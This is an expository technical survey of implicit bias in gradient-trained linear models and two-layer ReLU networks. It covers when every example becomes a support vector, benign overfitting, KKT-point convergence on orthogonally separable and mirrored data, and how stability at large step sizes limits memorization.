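If every example is a support vector, the max-margin classifier's output on each one equals its label, +1 or −1, so the classifier is also the minimum-norm solution of regression on those labels. Gradient descent from zero then reaches the same classifier with the squared loss as with the logistic loss. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) connects this to experiments in which networks trained with the squared loss classified about as well as those trained with the usual classification loss.

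Hsu and colleagues give an exact condition for this, assuming that the inputs are linearly independent. Leave out example i, and let ŵ₋ᵢ be the minimum-norm solution for the other n − 1 examples. Every example is a support vector if and only if

ŵ₋ᵢ·zᵢ < 1 for every i.

When example i is added back, the minimum-norm solution must keep its outputs on the other examples, so it can move only along the part of zᵢ perpendicular to them. The coefficient of this move is (1 − ŵ₋ᵢ·zᵢ) divided by the squared length of that part, and it is also the coefficient of zᵢ in the new solution. The max-margin conditions require nonnegative coefficients. If the other examples already give example i an output above 1, its coefficient is negative, and the minimum-norm and max-margin solutions differ.

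For the signed inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1), the minimum-norm fit to the first is (1, 0), which gives the second an output of 3. The max-margin classifier is also (1, 0), because it only requires outputs of at least 1. Regression requires both outputs to equal 1, so its solution is (1, −2). The two classifiers disagree on the new input (1, 1), where max-margin gives 1 and regression gives −1. If each example also has an extra coordinate of its own, with size s, the minimum-norm fit to the first example gives the second an output of 3/(1 + s²). This output is below 1 when s² is above 2, so both examples are then support vectors.

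High-dimensional random inputs have a similar effect, because each example has a large part that the others do not share. Suppose that each of the d coordinates is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input then has a squared length of about d, while the dot product of two different inputs is typically about √d in size. The leave-one-out output is roughly a sum of n random terms of size 1/√d, so it behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation √(n/d). The largest of n such outputs is about √(2 log n) · √(n/d), which is below 1 when

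d > 2n log n.

For 1,000 examples, this is about 13,800 dimensions, compared with 500 for separability.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a dimension d of order n log n is enough when the coordinates are independent and have light tails. Their lower bound for Gaussian inputs was weaker, requiring only that d grow faster than n. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that order n log n is also necessary for a broad class of independent coordinates. For Gaussian coordinates of equal variance and fixed labels, they prove a sharp threshold at 2n log n as n grows. They also simulated 400 datasets at each combination of n and d for six distributions, and the transition appeared at the same place for all six. This is good evidence that the threshold does not require Gaussian coordinates, but the simulations only covered independent ones.

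Counting coordinates is misleading when their variances differ, so Hsu and colleagues replace d with two effective dimensions. The first is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, and it must be much larger than n. The second is the sum of the variances divided by the largest variance, and it must be much larger than n log n. One coordinate with a dominant variance can keep the second dimension small no matter how many weak coordinates there are.

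Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 training points on a line, which they expand into 32,769 sine and cosine features. In one case the effective dimensions are about 108 and 22, all 32 points are support vectors, and the max-margin and minimum-norm functions are identical. In the other they are about 3.2 and 2.2, only 18 points are support vectors, and the two functions visibly differ. The first case does not meet the theorem's conditions, since n log n is about 111, more than either effective dimension. The theorem would not cover these features anyway, because they are all computed from the same number and so are not independent. Kaushik and colleagues extend the theory to such dependent features, but in their main worked model the guarantee requires more than n³ features.

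Classical error bounds are uninformative in this regime. One grows with the share of examples that are support vectors, which is now 100%, and the margins are too small for the margin bound to help. Yet Hsu and colleagues show that the classifier's test error can tend to zero in a model where a few high-variance coordinates carry the signal and very many low-variance ones make the fit possible.

### Appended noise and the squared hinge loss

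Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, works out how the max-margin classifier uses the informative coordinates in a similar setting. Each input consists of a fixed number of informative coordinates x, with almost any distribution, followed by a long noise vector ξ. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Let v be the weights on x and u the weights on ξ.

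The max-margin problem is to minimize |v|² + |u|² while keeping y(v·x + u·ξ) at least 1 on every example. For a given v, an example with y(v·x) ≥ 1 needs nothing from the noise. Any other example has a shortfall of 1 − y(v·x), which u has to supply. If the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular, u can supply each shortfall separately, and each adds its square divided by |ξ|² to |u|². The best v therefore minimizes

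|v|² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ v·xᵢ)² / |ξᵢ|².

After division by n, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving the average squared hinge loss on the ordinary coordinates, with each example weighted by 1/|ξ|². In the conference version, Shamir uses Gaussian noise of equal variance, so the noise vectors have almost equal lengths and the average is unweighted. The squared hinge loss appears even though gradient descent was minimizing the logistic loss. Shamir also proves that the noise weights have a vanishing effect on new inputs, so in the limit the predictions depend only on v.

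This result holds even if some examples are not support vectors, meaning that their y(v·x) is above 1 and they contribute nothing to the sum. But it requires a very large dimension. In the Gaussian case, n³ log(d)/d must tend to zero, and for 1,000 examples this ratio falls below 1 only at about 24 billion dimensions. Shamir did not try to find the weakest sufficient condition, so the result may hold in much lower dimensions.

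The squared hinge loss helps explain how a classifier can fit wrong labels without much harm. Suppose the ordinary coordinates separate the classes with some margin, and random errors flip a share p of the labels. Shamir proves that, for bounded inputs and small enough p, the limiting v still classifies every clean example correctly, while the noise coordinates fit the flipped labels. How small p must be depends on the data. For some symmetric distributions, any p below one half is small enough, but Shamir constructs other distributions on which minimizing the squared hinge loss gives a useless classifier.

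In regression the same mechanism can be harmful. In one of Shamir's examples, the label is exp(x₁), where x₁ is uniform on an interval centered at zero, and the squared length of the noise is proportional to the label. The best linear predictor gives x₁ a positive weight. But the examples with large labels have long noise vectors, so fitting them through the noise adds little to the norm of the weights, and this reduces their influence on the weight of x₁. In the limit, the minimum-norm solution fits every training example while giving x₁, the only informative coordinate, a weight of zero.

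### Copies and distinct examples

Exact copies still have no effect on the max-margin classifier in this setting. An example and its copy have the same noise vector, so making up the shortfall of one also makes up the shortfall of the other. The sum in Shamir's derivation therefore has one term per distinct example. A new example with its own noise adds a term, even if its ordinary coordinates match those of an existing example.

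Consider a single ordinary coordinate, the background, and noise vectors of length 1. Some examples have a signed background value of +1, and a single exception has −1. If a distinct examples with perpendicular noise have the value +1, minimizing v² + a(1 − v)² + (1 + v)² gives

v = (a − 1)/(a + 2).

With one example on each side, v is 0. A thousand copies of the first example leave it at 0, but a thousand distinct examples raise it to 0.997. The classifier then fits the exception almost entirely through the exception's own noise.

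Real datasets also contain near-copies, such as several crops of one photograph or paraphrases of one sentence. Suppose that m examples have the same label and the same ordinary coordinates, and that the cosine of the angle between any two of their noise vectors is ρ. Supplying all their shortfalls adds as much to the squared norm of the weights as it would for m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) examples with perpendicular noise. This number stays below 1/ρ however large m becomes.

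| Examples with background value +1 | Equivalent number of distinct examples | Weight v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 exact copies | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 near-copies, ρ = 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 looser variants, ρ = 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 distinct examples, ρ = 0 | 1,000 | 0.997 |

A thousand close paraphrases would therefore count for little more than one example, while ten distinct examples would give v = 0.75. In high dimension, the number of examples that support a feature can matter a great deal, but only to the extent that their incidental details differ.

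## Networks with a hidden layer: which data conditions fix the final classifier

For a linear model on separable data, the training examples and the optimizer usually determine the direction the weights approach. With a hidden layer, gradient descent can take the weights toward different directions on the same data, depending on their starting values. Researchers have nevertheless found a few conditions on the data under which the final classifier is known.

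A two-layer network computes

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x).

Each of the network's m hidden units, or neurons, has a weight vector w_k and an output weight a_k. The activation function φ is either ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), or leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, αz), with slope α between 0 and 1 for negative z. A neuron is active on an example x if w_k·x is positive. A ReLU neuron learns only from the examples on which it is active, while a leaky ReLU neuron learns from every example.

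Multiplying all the parameters of this network by a positive number c multiplies its output by c². A network is homogeneous if, for some constant L, scaling its parameters by any positive c scales its output by c^L. As in a linear model, the predicted class then depends only on the direction of the parameter vector θ. Fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Language models rely on skip connections, which add a layer's input unchanged to its output and generally break this property.

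### Convergence to a KKT point

Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, published the main convergence result in 2020. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, restate it for gradient flow on a homogeneous network with the logistic loss. If the average loss over n examples falls below (ln 2)/n, the loss goes to zero, the parameters grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

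minimize |θ|² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example.

A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, so an average loss below (ln 2)/n over n examples means that the network classifies every example correctly. For 1,000 examples, the threshold is about 0.0007. The theorem assumes that training brings the loss below this threshold but does not prove it.

Solving this problem is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin, which is the smallest value of y·f(x) on the training set, divided by |θ|^L. Unlike the margin of a linear model, this margin is generally not a distance in the input space.

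Unlike in the linear case, the constraints for a ReLU network are not convex, so a point that satisfies the KKT conditions need not be optimal.

Lyu and colleagues give an example with six training inputs. The inputs (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have label +1, and their mirror images through the origin have label −1. The best ReLU network computes f(x) = x₁ with two neurons and has a normalized margin of 0.25. Another KKT point uses three neurons to compute

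f(x) = ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₁).

Both networks output exactly the label on all six examples, but the three-neuron network's parameter vector has a larger norm, so its normalized margin is only 0.21. On the new input (−1, 4), the two-neuron network outputs −1 and the three-neuron network outputs 0.5, so they predict different classes.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) prove in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that, on some datasets, a randomly initialized two-layer ReLU network has a positive probability of converging to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum.

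Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with positive output weights and is trained on two positive examples, (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25). If one neuron starts near the direction (0, −1), it is inactive on both examples and never moves. If the other starts near (0, 1), it has to fit both examples alone, and the normalized margin approaches 0.125. With one neuron for each example, the margin would reach 0.26.

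Vardi and colleagues also prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum once they fit the data, so depth alone does not cause the problem.

### Orthogonally separable data

A dataset is orthogonally separable if two inputs with the same label always have a positive dot product and two inputs with different labels never do. Any training example, multiplied by its label, could then serve as the weights of a linear classifier for the whole dataset. In *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, Phuong and Lampert (2021) introduced this condition and proved that the neurons of a two-layer ReLU network end up pointing in only two directions, whatever the network's width.

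Let w₊ be the shortest vector with w₊·x ≥ 1 on every positive example, and let w₋ be the shortest vector with w₋·x ≥ 1 on every negative example. Combined with the KKT conditions, the result is that the trained network computes a positive multiple of

ReLU(w₊·x) − ReLU(w₋·x).

Early in training, while the weights are tiny, each neuron either turns toward one class or becomes inactive on all the examples. A neuron that has turned toward the positive class is inactive on every negative example, and Phuong and Lampert prove that it stays inactive on them. From then on the network behaves like two linear models, each trained on one class and approaching the max-margin direction for that class.

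Their proof assumes gradient flow from very small weights with |a_k| = |w_k| for each neuron. It also requires the support vectors of each class to span the input space, a condition they think is probably unnecessary. Lyu and colleagues later showed that every KKT point computes the same function on orthogonally separable data. Any run of gradient flow that gets the loss below (ln 2)/n therefore ends at this classifier, even if it did not start from small weights.

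Phuong and Lampert tested the theorem on 500 synthetic examples in 20 dimensions. They used stochastic gradient descent instead of gradient flow and started from small but unbalanced weights. After 500 epochs, the weight matrix of a 100-neuron network had only two singular values noticeably above zero, and most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction.

Treating the two classes separately affects how much the network relies on shortcuts. Suppose photographs have a shape coordinate of 2 for cows and −2 for camels, and a background coordinate of 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The table gives the ratio of background weight to shape weight for the max-margin linear classifier and for the network's boundary w₊·x = w₋·x.

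| Training photographs | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass, camels on sand | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus cows on sand | 0 | 0.22 |
| The same, plus cows on sand and camels on grass | 0 | 0 |

In a linear model, cows on sand are enough to remove the background from the classifier, because one weight vector has to fit both classes. In the network, they correct only w₊, and w₋ still uses the background because the camels appear only on sand. The linear classifier correctly labels a cow with a faint outline on an unusually sandy background, (0.5, −3), but the network classifies it as a camel.

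These datasets are orthogonally separable only because the shape coordinate is larger than the background coordinate. If the shape coordinate is 1 and the background coordinate is 2, a cow on grass and a cow on sand have a dot product of 1 − 4 = −3, which violates the condition. Orthogonal separability therefore excludes datasets in which the shortcut is stronger than the intended feature and some examples contradict the shortcut.

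Neural collapse is the tendency of a trained network to give all examples of a class nearly the same last-layer features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves a weaker version for orthogonally separable data. By the end of training, the feature vectors of each class collapse onto a single line, though their lengths can still vary, and the lines of different classes are perpendicular.

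Min and colleagues extend the theorem to more than two classes, but under much stricter assumptions. Each neuron must start out roughly aligned with one class. For three classes and inputs of equal length, the product of μ_d and μ_s² must exceed 1/3, where μ_s is the smallest cosine within a class and −μ_d is the largest cosine between classes. The cosines between three classes cannot all be below −0.5, so μ_d is at most 0.5, and every pair of inputs within a class must have a cosine above about 0.82. They believe that this requirement comes from their method of proof and is not needed in practice.

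### Data with mirror images

Lyu and colleagues study leaky ReLU networks trained on linearly separable data that contain −x with the opposite label whenever they contain x. They prove that gradient flow from a small enough random start converges to the max-margin linear classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) for m neurons, even though the network could represent a curved boundary.

A formula for the activation function helps explain this. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively* (2024) uses the fact that leaky ReLU is the sum of a linear function and a multiple of the absolute value:

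φ(z) = ½(1 + α)z + ½(1 − α)|z|.

A two-layer network without biases therefore computes a linear function plus an even function, which has the same value at x and −x. The two examples in a mirrored pair have opposite labels, so if the even part increases y·f(x) on one, it decreases y·f(x) by the same amount on the other. Removing the even part never lowers the smallest margin and need not increase the network's parameter norm.

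This argument shows only that the best solution is linear, not that training reaches it. The six-example dataset above is also mirrored, and Lyu and colleagues adapt its poor KKT point to leaky ReLU. They therefore had to follow the whole training run to prove that small starting weights lead to the linear solution. They also make technical assumptions about the data and the flow, and they do not specify how small the starting weights must be.

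A developer who knows that the correct rule is linear can add a mirrored copy (−x, −y) of each example to any dataset. The copies have no effect on a linear model without a bias, because each has the same signed input y·x as its original, but they can change the final classifier of a network. Few real datasets have this symmetry already, because negating an input rarely produces an example of the opposite class.

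Lyu and colleagues also trained 100-neuron networks on 10 to 100 random points in 50 dimensions, apparently without mirrored copies. At every dataset size, the networks' test error was within two percentage points of the max-margin linear classifier's. Similar error rates are weak evidence that the classifiers are the same, although plots of the decision boundaries also looked alike. Training from small starting weights may produce linear classifiers on more kinds of data than the theorem covers.

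### Three added examples

Without the mirror images, gradient flow can miss the maximum margin even on simple data. Lyu and colleagues prove that three extra examples are enough to cause this in any linearly separable dataset. Let w* be the unit vector of the max-margin linear classifier and v a unit vector perpendicular to it. The added examples all have label +1:

- Hw*, which lies far from the boundary,
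- εw* + Kv, which lies close to the boundary and far to one side,
- εw* − Kv, which lies equally close to the boundary and far to the other side.

For large enough H and K and small enough ε, a leaky ReLU network that starts from small balanced weights converges to a multiple of φ(w*·x) with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m). This limiting classifier has a linear decision boundary, but its normalized margin is not the largest possible.

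The distant example dominates the early updates, so neurons with positive output weights turn toward w* and respond to it at full slope, while those with negative output weights turn toward −w* and respond only at slope α. The first group therefore grows faster, and in the limit the network behaves like a single neuron.

The other two examples make this outcome suboptimal. They are so close to the boundary that they become the support vectors of the best linear classifier. Because they lie symmetrically on either side of w*, the classifier's direction stays the same, but its margin shrinks to ε. A network could achieve a larger margin by pointing one neuron toward each of them, but its neurons have already aligned with w* or −w*.

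For a concrete case, start with (1, 0) labeled +1 and (−1, 0) labeled −1, and let α = 0.5. Add (10, 0), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), all with label +1. These values satisfy the data conditions of a more general theorem in the same paper. Training then leads to a normalized margin of 0.05, while the three-neuron network

f(x) = φ(0.5x₁ + 1.8x₂) + φ(0.5x₁ − 1.8x₂) − φ(−0.5x₁)

reaches 0.118.

A larger margin does not necessarily make a better classifier. If the coordinates again stand for shape and background, the two examples near the boundary are cows with faint outlines, one on grass and one on sand. The three-neuron network increases its margin by treating any strong background as evidence for a cow. It therefore classifies the camel on grass (−0.5, 3) as a cow, while the single-neuron solution uses only shape and classifies it correctly. The construction disproves the general claim that gradient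 flow maximizes the margin, but it does not show that the classifier gradient flow finds predicts badly.

The same outcome can also occur without a deliberate construction. According to Lyu and colleagues, this mainly requires that the examples have large dot products with one direction on average and that nearly all the support vectors belong to the same class.

### Nearly orthogonal data

When the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, each training example can be fitted with little effect on the others. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, study this case for leaky ReLU networks in which only the first layer learns. For inputs of equal length, their condition is that every pair has a cosine of absolute value at most

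α³/(3n).

Under this condition, the margin problem has only one KKT point, which is the global optimum. Gradient flow converges to it from any starting weights, and Frei and colleagues prove that the loss does fall below (ln 2)/n. Every example becomes a support vector, as in a linear model in very high dimension. Neurons whose output weights have the same sign become identical, and the decision boundary is linear.

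This boundary need not be the max-margin one. If the network has equally many neurons of each sign, its margin is at least (1 + α)/2 times the largest possible margin, or 55% of it when α = 0.1. The numbers of positive and negative neurons can also shift the boundary. With exactly perpendicular inputs of equal length, α = 0.1 and 90% of the neurons positive, I calculate that the negative examples end up 1.7 times as far from the boundary as the positive ones.

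Random data satisfy the condition only in extremely high dimension. For Gaussian inputs, Frei and colleagues require the dimension to grow roughly like n². With 1,000 examples, the constants in their condition imply about 250 million dimensions even for α close to 1, where the network is almost linear, and a million times as many for α = 0.1. In a linear model, by comparison, every example becomes a support vector at 13,800 dimensions.

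*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) extends the analysis to gradient descent with a fixed step size and to ordinary ReLU. In both kinds of network, all training examples approach the same normalized margin. In leaky ReLU networks, the neurons of each sign again line up in a single direction.

The weight vectors of the ReLU neurons do not have to lie along a single line. The stable rank of their weight matrix (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them) is bounded. It approaches about 2 for exactly perpendicular inputs, whereas for leaky ReLU it approaches 1. When the inputs are perpendicular, the examples that activate a ReLU neuron at the start of training determine what it can learn. Two runs on the same data can therefore give every training example an equal margin and still differ on new inputs.

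### Regression on orthogonal data

With the squared loss, the starting point can permanently affect the solution, as it does in linear regression. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) work out the whole training process for a two-layer ReLU network when the inputs are exactly perpendicular and have length 1. In the limit where the starting weights go to zero, the loss stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. At each drop, one more neuron grows from almost nothing and fits a new group of examples.

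A neuron can fit only examples on which it was active at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight. With random starting weights, this is about half of the examples of that sign that earlier neurons left unfitted. Town and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the order and timing of the drops from the data and the starting weights, without training the network. In an experiment with 64 inputs and six neurons, the drops came at the predicted times.

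About log n/log(4/3) neurons are enough to fit n examples with high probability, so about 24 are enough for 1,000 examples. The resulting parameter vector is usually not the shortest one that fits the data. The shortest solution uses one neuron for all the positive labels and another for all the negative ones. A random start is unlikely to include suitable neurons unless the width is exponential in n.

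Town and colleagues prove that for labels of bounded size, the solution's squared norm grows only like √n, as the minimum squared norm does. If all labels are ±1 and each new neuron fits exactly half of the remaining examples of its sign, the neurons' contributions to the squared norm add up to (1/√2 + 1/2 + 1/(2√2) + …), or about 2.4, times the minimum. The geometry of the data limits the norm here, but the random initialization determines how the neurons group the examples and thus which function the network learns.

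### How close real data come

Orthogonal separability is a condition on every pair of examples, and 1,000 examples form almost 500,000 pairs. A single wrong label usually violates it, because the mislabeled example resembles its true class more than the class it was assigned. Raw images almost never satisfy it either. Their pixel values are never negative, so two images that share a bright pixel have a positive dot product even when they belong to different classes.

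Min and colleagues found that subtracting the average image makes the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2 approximately satisfy the condition. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on these digits and found features close to the predicted structure. Projecting these features onto three dimensions gave an error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the raw pixels. This is the closest match to real data among these results, but it covers only three easily distinguished digits, and the theorem does not apply when the condition holds only approximately.

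CIFAR10's 50,000 training images are very far from nearly orthogonal. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, and any 50,000 vectors in that many dimensions include a pair whose cosine is at least 0.017 in absolute value. The theorem of Frei and colleagues applies only if no pair's cosine exceeds 0.000007 in absolute value.

Frei and colleagues also trained a 512-neuron network on CIFAR10, which violates the condition, to see whether its weights would become low-rank. With TensorFlow's default starting weights, the stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller starting weights, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. Low-rank weights can therefore appear on such data, but in this experiment they depended on the size of the starting weights, whereas the theorem for gradient flow holds for starting weights of any size.

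These theorems don't cover datasets that nearly meet their conditions. Data shatterability describes how easily ReLU neurons can separate small groups of examples from the rest. It is a matter of degree, so it can describe these datasets too.

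## Data spread and memorization in ReLU networks

A ReLU neuron with weight vector w and threshold b is active on an example x only if w·x is greater than b. Because of the threshold, its boundary need not pass through the origin and can separate a few examples at the edge of the dataset from the rest. A network of such neurons can fit the data using neurons that are each active on many examples, or using a separate neuron for each example. The positions of the inputs largely determine how easy it is to fit each example with a separate neuron.

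### Fitting points on a line

With a single input coordinate, such a network computes

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁x − b₁) + … + a_mφ(w_m x − b_m) + cx + c₀,

where φ is ReLU and the linear part at the end is an addition that simplifies the theory. The graph consists of straight pieces. Neuron k bends it at x = b_k/w_k, where the slope changes by |a_k w_k|.

Doubling w_k and b_k while halving a_k leaves the function unchanged, so many parameter values produce the same bend. Among these, a_k² + w_k² is smallest when |a_k| = |w_k|, where it equals 2|a_k w_k|, twice the size of the slope change at the bend. If the norm excludes the thresholds and the linear part, the minimum-norm fits are therefore those whose slope changes least in total.

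Ergen and Pilanci (2020) prove in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that one such fit joins neighboring points with straight lines, so it bends only at data points. They also trained networks on a small one-dimensional dataset and found that gradient descent came close to this fit when the starting weights were small.

Other fits can have the same norm. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all of them using the local curvature of the data, meaning whether the slope rises or falls at each point when straight lines join the points. Between a point where the slope rises and a neighbor where it falls, every minimum-norm fit is a straight line. Between two neighboring points where it falls, the fit can be any piecewise linear concave curve that lies above the joining line and below the extensions of the lines on either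 side. Between two neighboring points where it rises, the fit can be any piecewise linear convex curve that lies below the joining line and above those extensions.

Kumar and Haupt (2020), in *Convexifying Sparse Interpolation with Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, use a dataset of six points that illustrates the rule:

| Input x | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label y | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
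| Change of slope | | +10 | −5 | −5 | +10 | |

Joining the points gives a W whose middle peak has a flat top. The slope falls at both −0.2 and 0.2, so the minimum-norm fits can differ only between these two points. One fit keeps the flat top at height 1. Another extends the two sides of the peak until they meet at x = 0, at height 2. The total change of slope is 30 for both fits.

Including the thresholds in the norm removes the tie. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) explain in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* that a bend at x then contributes √(1 + x²) times as much to the norm. The single bend at 0 contributes 10, while the two bends at ±0.2 together contribute 10.2, so the pointed peak is the unique minimum. Kumar and Haupt trained networks from starting weights of about 0.001, and the outputs seemed to approach this fit as the number of neurons increased.

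The height of the peak depends on the spacing of the inputs. If the two points labeled −1 move from ±0.6 to ±0.21, the sides of the peak become 40 times steeper and meet at height 41, although every label is still 1 or −1. When inputs fall at random, some neighbors will be this close by chance. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the labels are also noisy, the average squared error of the minimum-norm fit goes to infinity as the dataset grows. On evenly spaced inputs with the same kind of noise, the error stays within a constant factor of the noise level.

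These theorems describe minimum-norm networks, but neither Hanin nor Joshi and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches them. Town and colleagues found that, on perpendicular inputs, it usually does not. Another approach is to ask which solutions gradient descent can stay at.

### The stability condition

Suppose the loss near a minimum has curvature (second derivative) λ in some direction. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the signed distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.4, a curvature of 4 gives a factor of −0.6, so the distance shrinks. A curvature of 6 gives −1.4, so the steps overshoot by more each time and the parameters leave the minimum. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest curvature is at most 2/η.

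In linear regression, the curvature is the same at all weights, so this condition limits the step size but does not favor any solution. In a network, the curvature depends on the parameters, so a large step size excludes some of the solutions that fit the data. Cohen and colleagues found in 2020 that the largest curvature often rises during training to about 2/η and then stays near that value, a regime called the edge of stability.

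Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, study every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the condition, whether or not it has reached a minimum. They start from an inequality that limits the weights of its neurons:

Σ |a_k| |w_k| g_k ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L).

Here L is half the mean squared error on the training set and R is the largest length of an input. The factor g_k depends only on the training inputs and the position of the neuron's boundary. To compute it, take the examples on one side of the boundary and multiply

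- the square of their share of the dataset,
- their average distance from the boundary,
- √(1 + |x̄|²), where x̄ is their mean.

Then do the same for the other side. The smaller result is g_k.

Suppose a network exactly fits five inputs at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the step size is 0.4, so the right side of the inequality is 2. A neuron with its boundary at 0.5 has two inputs on one side and three on the other. Its g_k is 0.29, so the inequality limits |a_k||w_k| to about 7. If the boundary is at 1.5, it separates only the last input from the others, g_k falls to 0.045, and the limit rises to about 45.

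The difference grows quickly with the size of the dataset. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, a neuron that separates a single example from the rest has a squared share of the data of one millionth, compared with a quarter for a neuron that splits the data in half.

When a network fits every example, the curvature of the loss comes from averaging a contribution from each example. An example contributes nothing to the curvature along the parameters of a neuron it doesn't activate, so if only one of n examples activates a neuron, averaging divides that example's contribution by n. Liang and colleagues also argue informally that once such a neuron has fitted its few examples, almost no gradient remains to move its boundary back toward the rest of the data.

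### Half-space depth and corners of the convex hull

The half-space depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that a cut through it can leave on one side, counting points on the cut. For five points on a line, a cut at the median leaves three points on each side, so the median has depth 3/5. The two points next to it have depth 2/5, and the end points have depth 1/5.

For any depth T, a neuron whose boundary misses the region of points at least that deep is either active or inactive throughout the region, so it adds only a linear function there. A neuron can bend the function inside the region only if its boundary crosses it, which leaves at least a share T of the data on each side. Such a neuron's g_k cannot be very small, so the stability condition limits its weights. The condition guarantees much less near the edge of the data.

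A single neuron can isolate a data point exactly when the point is a corner of the convex hull of the inputs. A corner is a data point that is not a weighted average of the others, so some hyperplane separates it from all of them. A point that is such an average can't be isolated, because if w·x is at most b for every other point, it is also at most b for their average. The max-margin classifier depends on a different hull, that of the inputs multiplied by their labels.

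On a line, only the two end points are corners, but in a plane any number of points can be, for example when they all lie on a circle. Liang and colleagues use the term *data shatterability* for how easily ReLU boundaries can split a dataset into many small separate groups. As a rough measure, they propose one divided by the average depth of the data, with depths above 1/2 counted as 1/2. For 1,000 points on a line this is about 4, and for 1,000 points on a circle it is 1,000.

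### From low-dimensional data to a sphere

Liang and colleagues use depth to bound the generalization gap, which is the difference between the error on the training data and the error on new data from the same distribution. Their bound adds the share of data in the shallow region to a term for the network's complexity in the deep region, and they choose the depth that minimizes the sum.

For data spread evenly over several m-dimensional balls, which can be tilted in any way within a space of higher dimension d, the gap shrinks at least as fast as

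n^(−1/(2m+4)),

up to logarithms and constants that may depend on d. The exponent depends only on m because the data restrict how boundaries can cut them. A hyperplane in 500 dimensions generally meets a line in just one point, so on that line a neuron can do no more than add a single bend.

The bound still shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. Halving it takes 64 times as many examples for data on lines and about 17 million times as many for data on 10-dimensional pieces.

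The bounds worsen as the inputs move toward the surface of a ball. Liang and colleagues study distributions in which a share ε^α of the inputs lies within distance ε of a sphere of radius 1, so a smaller α puts more of them near the surface. In five dimensions, their formulas give the following rates:

| α | Inputs within 0.1 of the sphere | Proved upper bound on the gap | Fastest possible bound |
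|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | n^(−0.14) | n^(−0.71) |
| 1.5 | 3% | n^(−0.09) | n^(−0.43) |
| 0.3 | 50% | n^(−0.03) | n^(−0.13) |
| 0.1 | 79% | n^(−0.01) | n^(−0.05) |

The last column comes from a separate theorem about networks for which the sum in the inequality is at most 1. No bound that covers all of these networks can shrink faster than the rate in that column. The two columns are far apart, so the true rates are uncertain, but the rates in both columns get worse as α falls.

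If all the inputs lie exactly on the sphere, each one is a corner of the hull, and a network can memorize any set of labels while remaining stable. Liang and colleagues construct one directly. For each example x_k with a nonzero label, they add a neuron with weight vector x_k and a threshold between 1 and the largest dot product of x_k with any other input. Only x_k activates this neuron, and its output weight is set to produce the right label. After rescaling each neuron without changing its output, the largest curvature is at most

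1 + (D² + 2)/n,

where D is the largest absolute value of a label. For 1,000 examples with labels ±1, this is 1.003, so the network is stable at any step size up to about 1.99.

This construction requires the thresholds. Without them, every neuron is active on half of the sphere, and Liang and colleagues obtain a gap of about n^(−1/4) for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere.

### Experiments on memorizing noise

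To see whether training behaves this way, Liang and colleagues compared 2,000 points on a sphere in 50 dimensions with 2,000 points on 20 lines in the same space. The labels came from a fixed quadratic function plus noise of variance 1. They trained networks of 1,024 neurons for 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.4 and measured the squared error against the noise-free labels of the training inputs, so a network that fits the noise exactly has an error of about 1.

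The error was 1.02 on the sphere and 0.07 on the lines. In both runs the largest curvature oscillated around 5, which is 2/η. In the network trained on the sphere, most neurons were active on less than 10% of the examples, and many of these had large weights. In the network trained on the lines, many neurons were active on 10% to 40% of the examples.

A second experiment compared 30,000 MNIST digits with 30,000 Gaussian inputs of the same dimension, 784. A fixed network generated the labels for both, again with noise of variance 1. On the Gaussian inputs, the trained network fitted the noise within a few hundred steps. On the digits, the error against the noise-free labels began to rise only after thousands of steps and was larger for images of low depth.

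The Gaussian result fits the theory well, because Gaussian inputs lie close to a sphere and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a neuron can easily isolate any of them. The digits are a less exact test of the theory, because they lie only approximately on low-dimensional pieces.

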